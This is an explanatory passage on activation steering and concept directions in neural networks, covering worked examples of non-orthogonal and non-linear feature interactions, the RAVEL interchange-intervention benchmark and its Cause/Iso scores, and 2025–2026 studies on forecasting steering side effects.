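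The same procedure introduces a side effect if the network's own steps are not perpendicular. Suppose the steps are again (1, 0) for colour and (0.6, 0.8) for shape, estimated from balanced data. Adding the colour vector then changes only colour. Turning the two vectors apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular gives (0.95, −0.32) for colour. Adding this new vector is the same as adding 1.19 colour steps and subtracting 0.40 shape steps, so it changes shape as well. Before applying the penalty, one needs to know whether the overlap comes from the sample or from the network.

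### From one layer to the next

Concepts that are orthogonal in one layer can also lose their right angle in the next. Suppose a layer represents colour as 1 or −1 in its first coordinate (red or blue) and shape as 1 or −1 in its second (square or circle). The next layer copies both and adds a third coordinate,

max(0, colour + shape),

which is 2 for a red square and 0 for the other three combinations. The difference vector for colour changes from (2, 0) to (2, 0, 1), and the one for shape from (0, 2) to (0, 2, 1). Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.2.

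The effect of steering now also depends on the input. Turning a blue square red raises the third coordinate by 2, while turning a blue circle red leaves it at 0. If later layers use this coordinate to classify shape, changing the colour will affect the classification of squares but not of circles. A linear layer can also tilt the vectors, but the effect would then be the same for every input. Real networks stack dozens of non-linear layers, and Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that orthogonal directions need not act independently when researchers intervene on them.

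In this example the effects are not additive. Starting from a blue circle, changing only the colour or only the shape leaves the third coordinate at 0, but changing both raises it to 2. Mueller and colleagues measured near-perfect additivity, which suggests that such interactions between pairs of features caused few of the side effects they observed. Later layers could still respond differently to the same feature in different sentences.

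An intervention can test independence directly. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) examines two directions linked to whether a language model bases its answer on the text in its prompt. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarity between them was 0.146, which is small but 5.7 standard deviations from chance in 1,536 dimensions. The test adds one direction while continuously removing the other from the running representation, so that later layers cannot restore it. The added direction kept its effect in three of four cases. In the fourth, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

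### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark for such tests. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes, such as a city's country, language and continent. The test is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the model, Llama2-7B, on a prompt about Paris and replaces one part of its representation with the corresponding part from a prompt about Tokyo. If that part encodes only the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still output French as the language spoken there.

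*Cause* is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes to the new value, and *Iso* is the share in which the other attributes stay as they were. The final score is their average:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

| Method for choosing the part | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
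| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS learns a subspace by training on the interventions themselves, and the multi-task version is also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged. As a baseline, an intervention that does nothing scores about 50%, with a Cause of about 0 and an Iso of about 1, because the test focuses on prompts that the model answers correctly. The first three methods scored below this baseline.

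All the methods except the autoencoder divide the space with an orthogonal matrix, so the part they replace is at right angles to everything left in place. Orthogonality did not isolate the attributes, however, and every supervised method had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, although multi-task DAS could separate language from continent. Separation can improve with depth. The Iso score for country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 of the model's 32 layers.

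Later benchmarks kept this design. *SAEBench* (2025) adapts it to sparse autoencoders. *MIB* (2025) applies it to the country, continent and language of cities, and half of its prompts are about the changed attribute. It reports that methods can generally separate the three attributes. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) applies Cause and Iso to the classes and attributes in ontologies.

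A strong effect learned with DAS can reflect the training objective more than the place where the network keeps the concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared the effects of copying learned parts of a representation with the effect of copying the whole representation, which involves no training. On RAVEL's task of naming a city's language, a single direction learned with the usual DAS objective changed a Llama model's output more than the whole representation did in all 100 test pairs. The effects of perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole, so if one part moves the output by 3 units and the whole moves it by 1, the remaining parts must move it back by about 2. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the whole representation's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

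### Can a cosine forecast side effects?

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness, in each of three language models. Another model then scored the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a reliable side effect. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained 23%.

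No cosine measure could have predicted these effects very well, because the cosine of A with B is the same as that of B with A, while steering A often affects B differently from how steering B affects A. Where both effects were reliable, they had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The colour and shape scores above show the same pattern with perpendicular vectors. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how later layers transform a steering vector and then applying probes to the result. This predicted the sign of 68–78% of the major side effects they flagged, without any steering.

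Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared cosines with side effects in 1,176 measurements on seven behaviours and four models. The rank correlation between the signed cosine and the signed effect was 0.29. The correlation between their sizes was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. A cosine may weakly predict the direction of a side effect, but in these models a smaller cosine did not mean a smaller side effect. Depth mattered more. For pushes of the same relative strength, the average side effect was largest about 42% of the way through the network, where it was at least twice as large as at any other depth tested.

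### Changing the angle itself

The best evidence that the angles between feature vectors matter comes from an experiment that varied them. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with different penalties on the overlap between feature vectors, inserted each into Gemma 2 2B, and adapted the model to it using the same mathematics problems. They then replaced the feature for one male first name with the feature for another. The new name appeared in the model's answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, while accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

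Other measures of interference improved only slightly. The share of the original answer that remained after the swap rose from 76.3% to 77.3% under the strongest penalty, but it fell under the two weaker penalties. Swapping names is also an easy case, since changing who writes a letter does not change how many pages there are.

This result is consistent with the weak correlations that Ong and colleagues and Raj found. Miller and colleagues adapted the model to the new vectors, so the directions that later layers read could change along with the added directions. Without that adaptation, making two steering vectors perpendicular does not change the directions that later layers read.

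The studies also test different concepts. Some side effects follow from what the concepts mean, and no arrangement of vectors should prevent them. For example, a thorough answer is usually longer, and a city in Japan is normally in Asia. In Ong and colleagues' data, a single pattern, roughly the contrast between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. The grammar that Mueller and colleagues used lets voice, tense, sentiment and domain vary freely, so the side effects they found are harder to explain by what the concepts mean.

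The strength of the steering also matters. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models and found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Weak steering may therefore look selective only because its side effects are too small to detect, so a fair comparison of orthogonal and ordinary vectors has to match the size of the intended effect.
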